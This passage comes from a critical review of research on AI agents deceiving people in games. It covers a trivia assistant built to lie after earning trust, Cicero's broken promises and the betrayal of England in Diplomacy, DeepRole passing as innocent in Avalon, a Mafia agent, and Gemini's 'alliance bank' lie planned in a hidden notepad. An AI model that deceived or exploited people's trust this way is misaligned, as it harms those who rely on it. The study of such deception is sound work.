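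- The *data-driven model* was a neural network trained on how teams had actually divided their points. It used the results of the last five rounds.

Musaffar and colleagues programmed the assistant's lie, which was to back the wrong answer of the player who had been most accurate so far. The assistant chose only when to use it, so the paper's title slightly overstates what it learned. To simplify its planning, the researchers had it answer correctly whenever all three players were right, and wrongly whenever all three were wrong.

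The 13 teams that faced the data-driven attacker scored significantly lower than in their own first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive model also scored lower, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues nevertheless describe both attacks as effective. The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05). The later conference version, *Learning to Lie* (2026), adds that the cognitive model predicted trust nearly as well as the data-driven model.

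The data-driven result is good evidence that a lying assistant can harm a team, but weaker evidence that the model of trust made it more harmful. Any assistant that became less accurate after round ten would probably have lowered the score. A comparison with an assistant that tells the same number of lies at random times would help isolate the model's effect. The difference in results between the attackers provides some evidence of this effect, but they also differed in how far ahead they planned and how their rewards were defined.

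Players on the teams facing the data-driven attacker at least partly noticed the attack, and gave the assistant's answer steadily fewer points over the rounds. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the players' suspicion came too late to prevent the damage.

Language models had the same weakness. When the researchers gave four models the same histories and the players' chat and asked them to divide the points, the attack significantly lowered all four models' scores. Anyone who judges a source by its record is vulnerable to one that builds a good record and then lies, so the attack depends at least as much on its targets following a reasonable rule as on their making an error.

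### The deception bonus

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much a player can gain by building up a false expectation in an opponent. The opponent chooses moves based on how often the other player has made each move. One such opponent always picks the move that would have earned the most against all the other player's moves so far. This is the best approach if those moves are random draws from a fixed mix, but a deceptive player can exploit that assumption. Ahmadi and colleagues compare this to a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to a bet.

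Honest play here means announcing a fixed mix of moves, such as "heads half the time", and then following it. The *deception bonus* is the most a player could earn over all rounds from any sequence of moves, minus what the player would earn from the best announced mix.

One of their examples is matching pennies with an extra option. The opponent is the matcher, but can also sit out a round for a tiny payment, in which case the other player gets nothing. If the player announces a mix, the best they can do is zero, because any noticeable lean towards heads or tails lets the opponent win by matching it. Now suppose that the player says nothing and alternates, starting with tails. The opponent begins with heads, since it has no counts yet:

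| Round | Heads and tails so far | Opponent | Player | Player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Heads | Tails | +1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | Tails | Heads | +1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Sits out | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Tails | Heads | +1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Sits out | Tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | Tails | Heads | +1 |

The last two rows then repeat. Each choice of tails puts tails ahead in the count, so the opponent bets on tails just as the player switches to heads. After ten rounds the player has 6 points, the most any sequence can earn, and the deception bonus is 6.

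Under this definition, a well-balanced bluff in poker is not deceptive, because a player could announce the bluffing frequency without losing anything. Park and colleagues would still count the bluff as deception, so the two definitions differ on the kind of play that agents learn through self-play.

The bonus is zero if the opponent has one move that is always best, but it can be arbitrarily large if the payoffs are large enough. In games with random payoffs, Ahmadi and colleagues found that the average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, than in games where both could gain. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They prove that even approximating the best deceptive sequence is computationally intractable in general, including in two-player zero-sum games.

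No people took part in this study, and people do more than count past plays when they learn. The winning sequence in the example is "tails, heads, tails, heads", which most people would notice within a few rounds. A machine like Shannon's, which looks for patterns in successive plays, should also detect it quickly. The theory shows how a deceptive player could exploit a particular way of learning, but researchers would have to measure how closely people's learning matches it.

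### From two squares to a strategy game

The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues are the strongest evidence here that an agent can learn patterns in human choices in advance and use them against people it has not encountered before. But their adversaries had very little to learn. In the two-square task, the adversary could reward the left square, the right square, both or neither on each trial. A *StarCraft II* agent directs dozens of units, and its opponent can respond in far more ways than a participant in that task.

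A researcher could try the same method in StarCraft II, starting with the recorded human games from which AlphaStar learned. A network trained to imitate the players in those games would serve as the model of human choices. The researcher would freeze this network, train a second agent to beat it and then test that agent on people.

The main danger is that the second agent would exploit mistakes that the model makes and people don't. Ataraxos had a similar problem at Stratego when its search relied too heavily on patterns in its own network's play. Dezfouli and colleagues recognise the risk in their own work, because an adversary pushes the simulated person into situations absent from the original data, where the model's predictions may be poor. They used small networks partly to limit the risk. The drop from 76.4 per cent in simulation to 70 per cent with real people may reflect the problem,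 though they suggest the two groups of participants may simply have differed.

People can also change in ways that a frozen model does not allow for. The learner model follows a person's choices during a session, but it assumes that the person learns the way earlier participants did. Someone who works out that the trustee stops repaying in the later rounds will probably invest differently the next time. The rock-paper-scissors program handles such changes better because it updates its predictions after every move, but it needs part of each session to learn about the player.

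None of the sessions lasted long enough to show whether the effect shrinks as people gain experience. The trust game lasted ten rounds, the trivia game 25 and the two-square task 100 choices. The two-square task also paid a cent per reward, which gave people little reason to look for the trick. A better test would bring the same people back several times and pay them more.

The experiment should also include a second group that receives rewards the adversary chose for other people. If this group preferred the target square as strongly as the first group did, the reward schedule would work on people in general, and adapting it to each person's choices would have added nothing.

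## Promises and lies in Diplomacy

Meta's *Diplomacy* agent, Cicero, also plans using a model of human choices, but it plays a full board game and negotiates in ordinary English. Meta tried to make it honest. Park and colleagues later read its messages and called it an expert liar, though the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

### Why players need to be believed

Diplomacy is set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each command a country's armies and fleets and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Every turn starts with private, one-to-one negotiation. All players then submit their orders simultaneously, and nothing binds them to what they said.

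In Diplomacy, it is hard to advance alone. A unit attacking another of equal strength only causes a standoff unless a second unit supports the attack, and that second unit can belong to another country. A trusted player can get this support and can also persuade a neighbour to leave a border unguarded.

The scoring gives players a reason to turn on their allies. Most games end without an outright winner. In the league that Cicero joined, players in such games split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held. A player with 10 centres, facing six players with 4 each, gets 100/(100 + 96), or 51 per cent. Taking two centres from an ally raises that share to 63 per cent.

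### How Cicero writes a message

Meta (2022) describes Cicero as a dialogue model coupled with a strategic reasoning engine. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how the two fit together:

1. A network trained on human games predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit the player in question.
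2. Cicero chooses the orders that should do best against the predicted moves.
3. For the player it is writing to, it picks the moves that would help Cicero most, from among those the player might plausibly make. Cicero's orders and the partner's moves together form what Meta calls an intent.
4. A language model writes messages to fit the intent. It learned from 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages.
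5. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation ends, it plays the latest version.

The planning algorithm in the first step assumes that each player is trying to maximise

U = u − λD

where u is the player's expected score, D measures how far the player's strategy departs from what the human-trained network predicts, and λ sets the cost of departing. With a large λ the algorithm predicts typical human play, and with a small one it predicts strong play.

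Imitating human players alone would have made Cicero easy to deceive. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the imitation network assigns a probability of about 94 per cent to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England never agreed to do. The network now assigns 85 per cent to the move to Belgium, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. Planning corrects this prediction, since the move would be bad for England.

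Cicero plays the best response to what it predicts people will do, so it could benefit from their habitual mistakes, but its league games were not designed to test whether it did.

### How Meta built in honesty

The language model had to learn which messages go with which orders, but human players lie. If Germany promised to support England and then attacked, training on the raw record would teach the model to pair friendly promises with attacks. Meta therefore labelled each message with the orders an honest sender would have meant by it. A false promise of support got the label "support", so during play the model should promise support when the plan is to support, not when it is to attack.

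A separate network supplied the labels. Before training it, the researchers removed the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive. They found these by estimating how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

Meta trained Cicero's labelling network on a "truthful" subset of its data, but it trained the model that writes Cicero's messages on nearly the whole collection, including lies. Park and colleagues' statement that Meta trained Cicero on the "truthful" subset is therefore true only of the labelling network.

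During play, Cicero bases its messages on the orders it currently plans to submit, whoever it is writing to. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this maximises its honesty but risks telling opponents where it will attack. Two expert players, who also co-wrote the paper, judged unfiltered messages in 126 positions and found 93 per cent consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a model given the board state but not the planned orders.

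### How a promise can still fail

These measures tie a message to Cicero's plan at the moment of writing. The tie in the other direction, from an earlier promise to the final orders, is much weaker. Cicero chooses the order a that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected final score and τ(a) is the probability that a human in Cicero's place would choose that order after the same conversation. A promise matters here because it makes the promised order more probable. But Bakhtin and colleagues set λ to only 0.003 for this step.

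Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of the North Sea, and the network now gives staying out a probability of 50 per cent and invading 0.5 per cent. Because invading is a hundred times less likely, it receives a penalty of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, relative to staying out. Cicero will therefore break the promise if it calculates that invading would raise its final share of the score by more than about 1.4 percentage points. An average player's share is 14.3 per cent.

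Cicero's network estimates the expected score from the board and recent moves, but not from messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game. A human player who is thinking of breaking a promise has to consider who will trust them in later turns, but Cicero's calculation omits most of this loss of trust.

League turns lasted five minutes, so Meta ran a separate machine for Cicero's conversation with each opponent. Each machine restarted its work only when that opponent sent a message. Brown and colleagues note that Cicero's messages could therefore lag slightly behind its other conversations. For example, Cicero could assure England of something that a message from Germany had just made untrue.

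Promises about later turns were even less closely tied to the agent's planning, because the planner chose orders only for the current turn. A model of what people tend to propose supplied the rest of the intent.

Among the messages an early version of Cicero wrote in five games, annotators found 20 that contradicted the intent, and the filter for such contradictions caught only 13 of them.

Another filter may have favoured misleading messages. In sensitive situations, Cicero wrote eight candidate messages, estimated how each would change the recipient's next move, and discarded the three that were worst for its own score. Meta set the filter to apply about 15 per cent of the time, and meant it to stop Cicero from telling players that it was about to attack them. But the filter selected messages partly for what they led the recipient to expect, which comes close to deception as Park and colleagues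 define it. Because messages still had to fit the intent, the result was more likely to be a friendly message that left out the attack than a lie about it.

### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI agent. It sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. The seven players in each game share 100 per cent, so the opponents' average is just (100 − 25.8)/6. Equal players would each score 14.3 per cent, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

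Nine people had a higher average score than Cicero, but six of them had played only one game. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, Cicero came second, behind a player who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games.

Bakhtin and colleagues say they reached this level by controlling Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful". They also say that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. The league score does not measure how honest or helpful the messages were, or how often they contradicted Cicero's plans.

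### The transcripts

Park and colleagues searched transcripts from Meta's experiment for deception and found numerous examples that the original paper had not reported. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes Meta's paper for this omission. The paper acknowledges contradictory messages in general terms but does not describe them.

In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated. They argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its plans after promising to defend England, because it had already planned the betrayal with Germany.

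The order of the messages rules out a sincere promise that Cicero later abandoned for a better offer, but it does not show what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Cicero does not store an agreement with Germany as a commitment, so its plan could have changed between the two conversations and later changed back. The promise could also have concerned a later turn, for which Cicero had no real plan. Or the language model may have written a message that contradicted the plan, and the filter missed it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England.

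England was misled in any of these cases. Park and colleagues' definition of deception does not require premeditation. They would have made a stronger case by pointing to the pattern that Cicero's design allows, in which it gives different players incompatible assurances and then carries out whichever plan scores best.

Their other examples are simpler cases of this pattern. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Playing Austria in another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. Planning that recomputes the best orders after every message would produce such reversals without any false promise at the start.

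Cicero's explanation to Russia is weaker evidence than its attack, because the reason it gave may have had nothing to do with why it attacked. Its language model learned what people say after betraying someone, and Bakhtin and colleagues list explaining its own actions among the things Cicero could not control through intents.

The message about being on the phone with a girlfriend probably has a similar origin. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because players in the training data often chat about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet". Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have increased the other player's trust. Even if it did, the planner did not choose it for that purpose, because intents contain only moves on the board. The message is clearly false,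 but it is weak evidence of learned deception. The player's larger false belief, that Cicero was a person, came from Meta's decision not to tell players.

Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game against England and Germany, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. One win is not enough to show that deception helped. Their search for examples also cannot establish how often Cicero deceived people, or whether its human opponents did so more often.

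### Twenty-four games with people who knew

To measure this, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. In total, humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The human players, recruited from *Diplomacy* forums, received at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn instead of five, and they knew that some of their opponents were bots but not which ones.

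Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games. If everyone had played equally well, they would have won about 14, and they would have won 20 or more in about one in a hundred such studies. The final positions are better evidence of Cicero's strength. For all seven countries, Cicero finished with more centres on average than people playing the same country, although the gap ranged from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria.

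To compare words with deeds, the researchers trained a parser, a program that turns a message such as "I'm moving to Sweden" into a formal description of the move. They defined two measures. If player i tells player j that i will make move a, and Fᵢ is the set of orders that i finally submits, then

broken commitment = 1 if a ∉ Fᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

If i suggests move a to j, and Pⱼ is the set of orders that j planned before negotiating, then

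persuasion = 1 if a ∈ Fⱼ and a ∉ Pⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

The first measure takes the idea of a broken commitment from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which studied negotiation between *Diplomacy* agents. Neither formula refers to beliefs or motives. The table also includes the players' own marks for lies they sent and lies they suspected:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Sender marked a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Persuasion attempts that worked |
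|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | – | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | – | – | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 5.3% | – | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 2.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% |

The table's rates for lies that people marked in their own messages differ from the published ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7 per cent for messages to Cicero and 0.6 per cent for messages to humans, but they divide both counts (273 and 45) by all 7,395 messages that people sent. The table divides each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient. By this measure, people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other, whereas the published rates imply about six times.

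### Did Cicero break fewer promises than people?

On the raw figures, Cicero broke commitments to people half as often as people did to each other. If every message were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in a thousand studies. But messages from the same player are not independent, and a single person could account for several of the 35 broken commitments.

The program that detected broken commitments is a bigger source of doubt. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 that were deceptive. The program had flagged 20 of these, a recall of 0.71, but it had also flagged 19 that the experts considered honest, so its precision was 0.51. Almost half of the broken commitments in the table may be false alarms.

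Some of the parser's errors are easy to understand. When Italy promised to do something if it lost Serbia, the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes invented a move when a player only answered "Sure".

False alarms would not necessarily make Cicero look more honest relative to people. In the experts' sample, the program flagged about 0.4 per cent of honest messages. If that rate and the recall were the same for all senders, the corrected figures would be about 0.5 per cent for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6 per cent for people's messages to each other, a wider gap than before. But the parser may well misread human messages more often. If false alarms were about three times as common in messages between people as in Cicero's, the gap would disappear. The published check cannot rule this out because its sample mixed messages from people and Cicero.

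The choice of denominator for the rate of broken promises matters even more. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, and people sent about 107. An agent that sends twice as many messages will have a lower rate per message even if it breaks just as many promises. Across messages to all recipients, each copy of Cicero broke an average of 1.3 promises per game, and each person broke 1.4. The best denominator would be the number of promises made, because not every message contains a promise.

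The study supports the claim that Cicero's messages were less likely, on average, to contain a broken promise than a person's. But it gives little reason to think that someone would encounter many fewer broken promises over a whole game against Cicero than against a human in its place.

The detector also misses some deception by both sides because it looks only at single moves and checks back no further than the previous message. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey, played by Cicero, and deceived it, but the detector had no specific move to compare with Italy's orders. People often lie about relationships in this way, which may explain why they marked 273 messages to Cicero as lies while the detector found only 63 broken commitments.

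### Whom the players suspected

Human players marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as each other's, although the detector found fewer broken commitments in Cicero's. Players marked 1,005 of its messages, while the detector flagged 53. Even if players marked all 53, these would make up only 5 per cent of the messages they suspected.

The other suspicions could still have been right, since Cicero could mislead people in ways that the detector missed. But players' suspicions were little help in spotting lies even between humans. Players caught five of 45 lies, and 162 random guesses would have caught about three.

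Experts and senders often disagreed about which messages were lies. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, the senders had marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, with only 3 in common. Some players broke promises they had marked as true, either because they changed their minds or because they did not consider the promises lies.

Because people are bad at spotting lies, software like that studied in *Should I Trust You?* could be valuable. Wongkamjan's *publications* list includes another 2025 paper, on helping less skilled players with strategy.

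Players' suspicion of Cicero may have had more to do with knowing that they faced bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how well they identified them with an F-score, which combines precision P (the share of players labelled as bots who were bots) and recall R (the share of bots that players labelled correctly):

F = 2PR/(P + R)

The average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and the researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were bots. Tossing a coin for each opponent would give a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.5, for an F-score of 0.57. Labelling every opponent a bot would score 0.80.

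The players probably did better than that, since they treated Cicero differently from people. They lied to it more, and the researchers suggest this was because the players believed it would not hold a grudge. That belief was reasonable, since Cicero does not model relationships. But in a survey afterwards, only 29 per cent of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs".

### Did its messages persuade anyone?

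People and Cicero both suggested a move to the recipient in about 8 per cent of their messages. People followed a new suggestion from another person about twice as often as one from Cicero, a difference of 10 percentage points. The 8 per cent rate implies that Cicero tried to persuade people roughly 560 times and people tried to persuade each other roughly 180 times, which gives the difference a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 17 points. The detector was also more accurate here, with a precision of 0.81.

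The cause of the gap is less certain. Players who thought they had found the other humans had a good reason to work with them against a stronger machine. Cicero's suggestions might have fared better in the league, where nobody was looking for a bot. To find out how much of the gap comes from Cicero's writing, researchers would have to repeat the games without telling players that bots were present.

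Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, is harsher about Cicero's messages. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes him as calling them "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The second remark is hard to reconcile with his own study, which found few messages in which Cicero announced a move and then did not make it. He may have meant the many messages that announce no move.

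Whether the messages helped Cicero win is a separate matter. In the study's ablation, changing what copies of Cicero could say to each other made no clear difference to their results, but no people took part. Meta's own tests suggest that the opponent matters a great deal. Brown and colleagues put one agent in a game with six copies of another, so that an equally strong agent would score 14.3 per cent:

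| Single agent | Score against six agents that imitate people | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not given |
| Cicero sending none and ignoring others' messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Sending messages more than doubled Cicero's score against agents trained to imitate people. Removing the intents, which were supposed to keep Cicero honest, did not lower its score. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behaviour, so an agent could win them over by writing a lot, regardless of the content. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4 per cent.

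This looks like exploitation of a human habit, but it may be a habit only of the networks that imitate human players. Friendly players write to each other often in human games, and a network can learn to treat the messages as the cause of the friendship. People might not make that mistake. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 further games against people in which Cicero could send only information about moves. Comparing results with and without full messages is the right approach, but so few games could detect only a very large effect.

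### Can both accounts be right?

Park and colleagues found flagrant broken promises by Cicero, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found broken promises in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people. These findings are compatible. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, so at that rate about 40 would have contained broken commitments, or one per game, and anyone searching the transcripts for examples would have found plenty. The league rate could have been different, since turns were shorter and players did not know a bot was playing, but examples would have been hard to find only if the rate were far lower.

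This evidence does not support the stronger descriptions on either side. "Expert liar" implies that Cicero lied skilfully and gained from it, but nobody has measured the gain. Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that humans are more deceptive holds for the average message, but much less clearly for a whole game. They also count honest changes of plan and false promises together, so their figures cannot show how many of Cicero's broken commitments resembled the one to England.

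Meta has released Cicero's code, and Wongkamjan and colleagues logged its planned orders in their own games, so others could test the England case. They could repeatedly recreate the position, let Cicero agree the attack with Germany, and then have England ask for protection. They could then count in the log how often Cicero promised protection while its current orders were to attack. If it did so regularly, it would be hard to blame a stray error or a change of plan. If it promised protection only when its orders had changed, the fault would lie in planning that does not keep track of earlier promises.

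## Hidden-role and betrayal games with human players

In *Diplomacy*, everyone can see which country Cicero controls and knows that it wants to win. In a hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to a hostile side, and they do better the longer the others take them for allies. An agent on the hostile side can mislead people through its actions, its words, or both.

### Deceiving people without a word

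*The Resistance: Avalon* is a party game that people also play online. In the five-player version, two spies play against three members of the Resistance. The spies know each other, and one Resistance player, called Merlin, knows who they are. The other two Resistance players know only their own roles.

Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If it passes, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Only spies can choose failure, and the mission fails if any of them does. The spies win after three failed missions. The Resistance wins after three successes, unless the spy known as the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

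A spy can gain trust by letting a mission succeed. Suppose Ann and Ben go on the first mission while Clara, an ordinary Resistance player, stays behind. Clara knows that two of the other four players are spies, so she gives Ann a 50 per cent chance of being one. The mission then succeeds. What Clara should now think of Ann depends on how spies usually behave:

| How often a spy sabotages the first mission | Chance that Ann is a spy, given a success |
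|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
| Half the time | 38% |
| Never | 50% |

If Clara assumes that spies always sabotage, a spy who holds back will convince her that they are not a spy. She will still have reasonable doubts about Ann if she knows that spies hold back half the time. Holding back can therefore deceive a newcomer but leave an experienced player only uncertain, as a well-balanced bluff does in poker.

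### How DeepRole reasons about roles

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, present DeepRole, an agent that plays Avalon through proposals, votes and missions alone. It sends no messages and ignores those of other players. It uses the regret method behind Pluribus, with added reasoning about who might be who:

1. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible ways to assign the roles (10 pairs of spies, 3 choices of Merlin and 2 choices of Assassin).
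2. After each vote or mission, it updates the probability of every assignment.
3. It searches for a good strategy from the current position, for all the roles at once.
4. Neural networks estimate how the rest of the game will go, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end.

The update in the second step follows the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × c × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where pᵢ is the probability that player i would have acted as they did if they held the role in question. The factor c is 0 if the assignment contradicts what has happened, and 1 otherwise. It is needed because the other factors treat players one at a time. When a mission of two fails, each member considered alone could be an innocent whose partner was the spy, so the product leaves some probability that both are innocent. Since somebody must have sabotaged the mission, c removes that case.

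DeepRole takes the values of pᵢ from its own strategy, as if every other player were a copy of it. It learns to pass as innocent for the same reason. If its spies voted in ways that Resistance players never do, the copies would identify them at once and the spies would lose. The regret totals therefore favour actions that fit both roles, and sabotage when it is worth the exposure. Serrino and colleagues trained the networks for about 48 hours on 480 processor cores, without data from human games.

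### DeepRole's results with people

DeepRole then played on the website ProAvalon.com, where people knew which players were bots. Serrino and colleagues compared what happened when DeepRole or a person took the fifth seat in a group. The table gives the fifth player's win rate with one standard error, and the number of results in brackets:

| Fifth player | Win rate as a spy | Win rate in the Resistance |
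|---|---|---|
| DeepRole with four people | 67.4 ± 7.1% (43) | 51.4 ± 8.2% (37) |
| Person with four people | 59.7 ± 1.9% (670) | 40.3 ± 1.5% (1,005) |
| DeepRole with four DeepRoles | 65.6 ± 0.9% (3,000) | 34.4 ± 0.7% (4,500) |
| Person with four DeepRoles | 57.8 ± 2.0% (595) | 25.6 ± 1.5% (856) |

In games with four people, DeepRole won more often as a spy than a person did, but the gap of 7.7 percentage points is only about one standard error. Its spy partner in those games was a person, who could talk for both of them.

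Across both roles, DeepRole won 60.0 per cent of its games with four people, compared with 48.1 per cent for a person playing with four others. Part of this lead comes from the draw of roles. Spies win more often than the Resistance, and DeepRole was a spy in 43 of its 80 games, when 32 would be expected. With the usual mix of roles, it would have won about 57.8 per cent, and its lead would fall to roughly 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

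The games with four DeepRoles are stronger evidence. When the human player belonged to the Resistance, both spies were DeepRoles, and the spies won 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent when all five players were DeepRoles. People were clearly worse than DeepRole at stopping DeepRole spies.

A win for the spies doesn't show that they deceived the human player. The human was sometimes Merlin, and the Assassin could win by working out who Merlin was. In one game that Serrino and colleagues describe, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without a spy, which gave the role away, and DeepRole's Assassin guessed correctly. The human also couldn't discuss the game with the other players, because DeepRole ignores the chat.

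A clearer case of a false belief comes from a game in which the agent, playing Merlin, was on the human player's side. In his recorded commentary, the player grew exasperated with the agent because it kept rejecting teams that he knew had no spies. He thought it had missed the obvious. Serrino and colleagues say that it was rejecting good teams in order to look ignorant. This fooled an ally, but it was useful for hiding Merlin's identity from the Assassin.

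The website's records could show how often DeepRole's spies deceived people. A researcher could compare how often human Resistance players approved teams that included a DeepRole spy with how often they approved teams that included a human spy. The bots' silence would not distort the comparison much, because people knew that the bots never spoke.

### A language model in Mafia

Players of Mafia have little evidence except what other players say. Each round, everyone discusses who might belong to the secret mafia and votes one player out. The mafia then confer privately and eliminate one of the bystanders. They win if they outnumber the bystanders, who win by voting out every mafia member.

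Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, put a language-model agent into 21 online games of Mafia with 64 people in total. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including two or three mafia. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its prompt stated its role, so it was deceiving on instruction when it played as mafia, and its training had not rewarded it for winning the game.

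Most language-model agents for such games speak when their turn comes. Here people could write at any moment, so the agent used one call to the model to decide whether to wait or send a message, and a second call to compose the message. If the agent had written less than its share of the messages, the prompt instructed it to speak up, and if it had written more, to listen. Before sending a message, the program waited one second per word to imitate typing.

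The agent wrote about as often as the people did, but its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for theirs. The players knew that one of them was an AI agent, and 59.6 per cent correctly identified it when asked afterwards. That is about four times the rate expected from random guessing, which would be right about 15 per cent of the time with six or seven other players to choose from. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as people struggling to detect the agent.

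The survey also doesn't measure how well the agent concealed its role, because it covered only whether players could identify the language model. A bystander who is sure that "Jackie" is the language model still doesn't know whether Jackie is in the mafia.

Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander. The mafia result is based on very few games. If the roles were random, the agent would have been mafia in only five or six of the 21. An agent that won three games out of six could have a true win rate anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. The mafia also win as a team, and the agent's partners were people, so its wins also depended on how they played. The researchers released the votes and messages, so others could check whether players voted against the agent less often than against human mafia members.

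The most talkative player in a round was the most likely to be voted out, which suggests that an agent could avoid suspicion without lying by talking less. The agent's rule of talking about as much as the average player could protect it in either role, though the researchers wrote that rule, not the agent. Accusations may also cause talk, since players under suspicion have to defend themselves. In that case, staying quiet would protect the agent less than the pattern suggests.

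People may get better at spotting such agents with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students tried to tell people from language-model impostors over several rounds of a social deduction game. They improved to an F-score of 86.7 per cent, using knowledge they shared with one another. The best language model scored 68.4 per cent on the same task, barely more than the 65.1 per cent for labelling every player human. Here too, the students were trying to identify machines rather than detect lies.

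In other Mafia studies, including *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) and *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), every player is a language model. *Hidden in Plain Text* uses an automated detector to compare the models' transcripts with human ones.

Avalon and Mafia are also simpler than a hidden-role video game such as *Among Us*, where an impostor has to move around a map, pretend to do repairs and avoid being seen near a victim. An agent could be convincing in the discussion and still lose because another player saw it somewhere suspicious.

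### So Long Sucker: models that people beat easily

*So Long Sucker* is a four-player game designed in 1950 by a group that included the mathematician John Nash. Players place chips on piles, capture piles and eliminate one another until one is left. Nobody's side is secret, but players need temporary allies and have to betray them to win.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published web report, describes two experiments from early 2026 with the game. In the first, language models played 146 games against one another. In the second, visitors to the website played against three models at a time, knowing their opponents were AI.

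Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best in the longest games between models, in part through what the report calls the "alliance bank". It offered to keep another player's chips safe in what it called a bank, promised to return them later and then declared the bank closed. The report claims that Gemini never technically lied, but most people would call it a lie to promise to return chips without intending to.

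The models could write in a private notepad that other players did not see, which gives some evidence of what they planned. In one case, Gemini wrote that it should join Blue in eliminating Yellow and then betray Blue, but it publicly told Yellow that they could both win by working together. The report counts 107 such contradictions. They are better evidence of deception than a broken promise alone, because the model already planned the betrayal when it made the offer. But the count covers only models that used the notepad, which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B never did in these games.

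The models had far less success once a person was playing:

| Model | Share of games won against other models (longest games) | Share of games won with a person at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 9.4% |

People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all four players were equally good. The three models won the other 11.6 per cent, an average of 3.9 per cent each. Gemini won 3.7 per cent, close to that average, so it no longer had an advantage over the other models.

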